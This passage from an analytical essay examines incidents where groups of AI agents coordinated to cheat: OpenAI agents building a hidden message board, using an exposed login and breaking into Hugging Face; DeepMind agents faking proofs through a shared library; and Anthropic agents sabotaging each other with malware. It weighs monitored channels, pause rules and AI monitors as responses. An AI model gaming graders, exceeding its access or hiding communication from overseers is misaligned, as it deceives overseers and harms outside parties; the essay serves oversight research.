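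### Nobody ran the isolated agents

None of these incidents shows how much the same agents would have cheated without a link between them. Many of OpenAI's agents never found the board, but they aren't a fair control group because most of them had easier tasks or less computation.

Isolated agents would certainly have done some of this. In May, one of OpenAI's agents needed a missing file and used somebody's exposed login to look for it on Hugging Face, apparently without help from any other agent. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute all 700 agents' participation in the July attack to the board, though hundreds of them would probably never have thought of it on their own.

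In DeepMind's case, The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the agents that exposed it. This is probably right about the first agent to cheat, which found the trick by itself, but less convincing for the agents that copied the trick from the library. Suppose each agent working alone had a 1% chance of finding it. In a group of 100, one agent on average would cheat, instead of 14. But that agent might have had time to fake all 34 proofs, and the overseer would then have received just as many false results and no warnings.

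The split into cheats, converts and protesters also appeared in separate runs, so it was not a chance result of the first run. But the published accounts describe no run without the library, so the repeated runs don't show what effect the library had. DeepMind could test this by running the same problems with the library switched off, and then with a library that opens only after the run.

Some effects of a link between agents are clear without a comparison to unlinked agents. OpenAI's agents tried to find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted its work, but by then the agent had stopped running. An isolated agent could not have learned the answer, but an agent on the board could arrange for a message to reach the others, and one agent got part of the answer this way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably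 couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

Incidents are also weak evidence of how common the problem is. People write reports about groups of agents that break into a company, not about groups that share a channel and do their work, which makes the problem look more common. But outsiders discovered the wiki only after weeks of use, and there may be other boards that nobody has found, which would make the problem look rarer. Nobody knows which error is larger.

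### The case for monitored channels

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that developers should give agents official channels that humans and other agents can inspect. Without official channels, agents may build their own, as OpenAI's did, and a hidden channel is harder to watch. Honest agents also can't object to cheating unless they can see it.

The paper draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. It treats the library as such a resource, which the false proofs polluted. A better grader would help, but the paper predicts that agents will keep finding new flaws in it, so it also recommends penalties that increase with repeated offences, a way to settle disputes, and some role for the agents in making the rules.

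OpenAI's experience supports the case for monitoring, though not necessarily for official channels. The company had a system for reading its agents' reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

However, someone also has to understand a warning and act on it. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run using an improvised board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. An official channel would have been easier to read, but the staff had already seen the activity and didn't realize how serious it was.

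Speed is another difficulty. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. DeepMind's agents finished their problem set in 27 minutes. To stop something that fast, the overseer would need an automatic pause or would have to keep each new proof out of the library until a second check was complete. That check would also delay honest agents building on each other's work.

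At ten seconds each, reading the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's board would take a person more than 190 hours, so in practice other AI models have to do most of the reading. Anderson recommends using a different model from the one being observed, ideally from another developer, to avoid correlated failures.

An official channel also doesn't stop agents from talking elsewhere. Abbink and colleagues found the same with people. DeepMind's agents had private messages as well as the public board, and Clark reports that the trick later spread from agent to agent by message.

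It is also not obvious that agents should be able to punish each other. Anderson points out that in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, some agents tried to shut the others down and sabotaged them with increasingly aggressive malware. Agents that could delete false proofs could also delete good ones, by mistake or to get ahead. It would be safer to let them flag a proof and let the overseer or a separate system decide whether to delete it.

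A feedback line that someone reads would be a much smaller change. DeepMind's agents used theirs without prompting. An overseer could freeze the library after several independent complaints about the same proof, until someone had looked at that proof. The overseer would first need some runs with a sound grader to measure how often agents complain when nothing is wrong.
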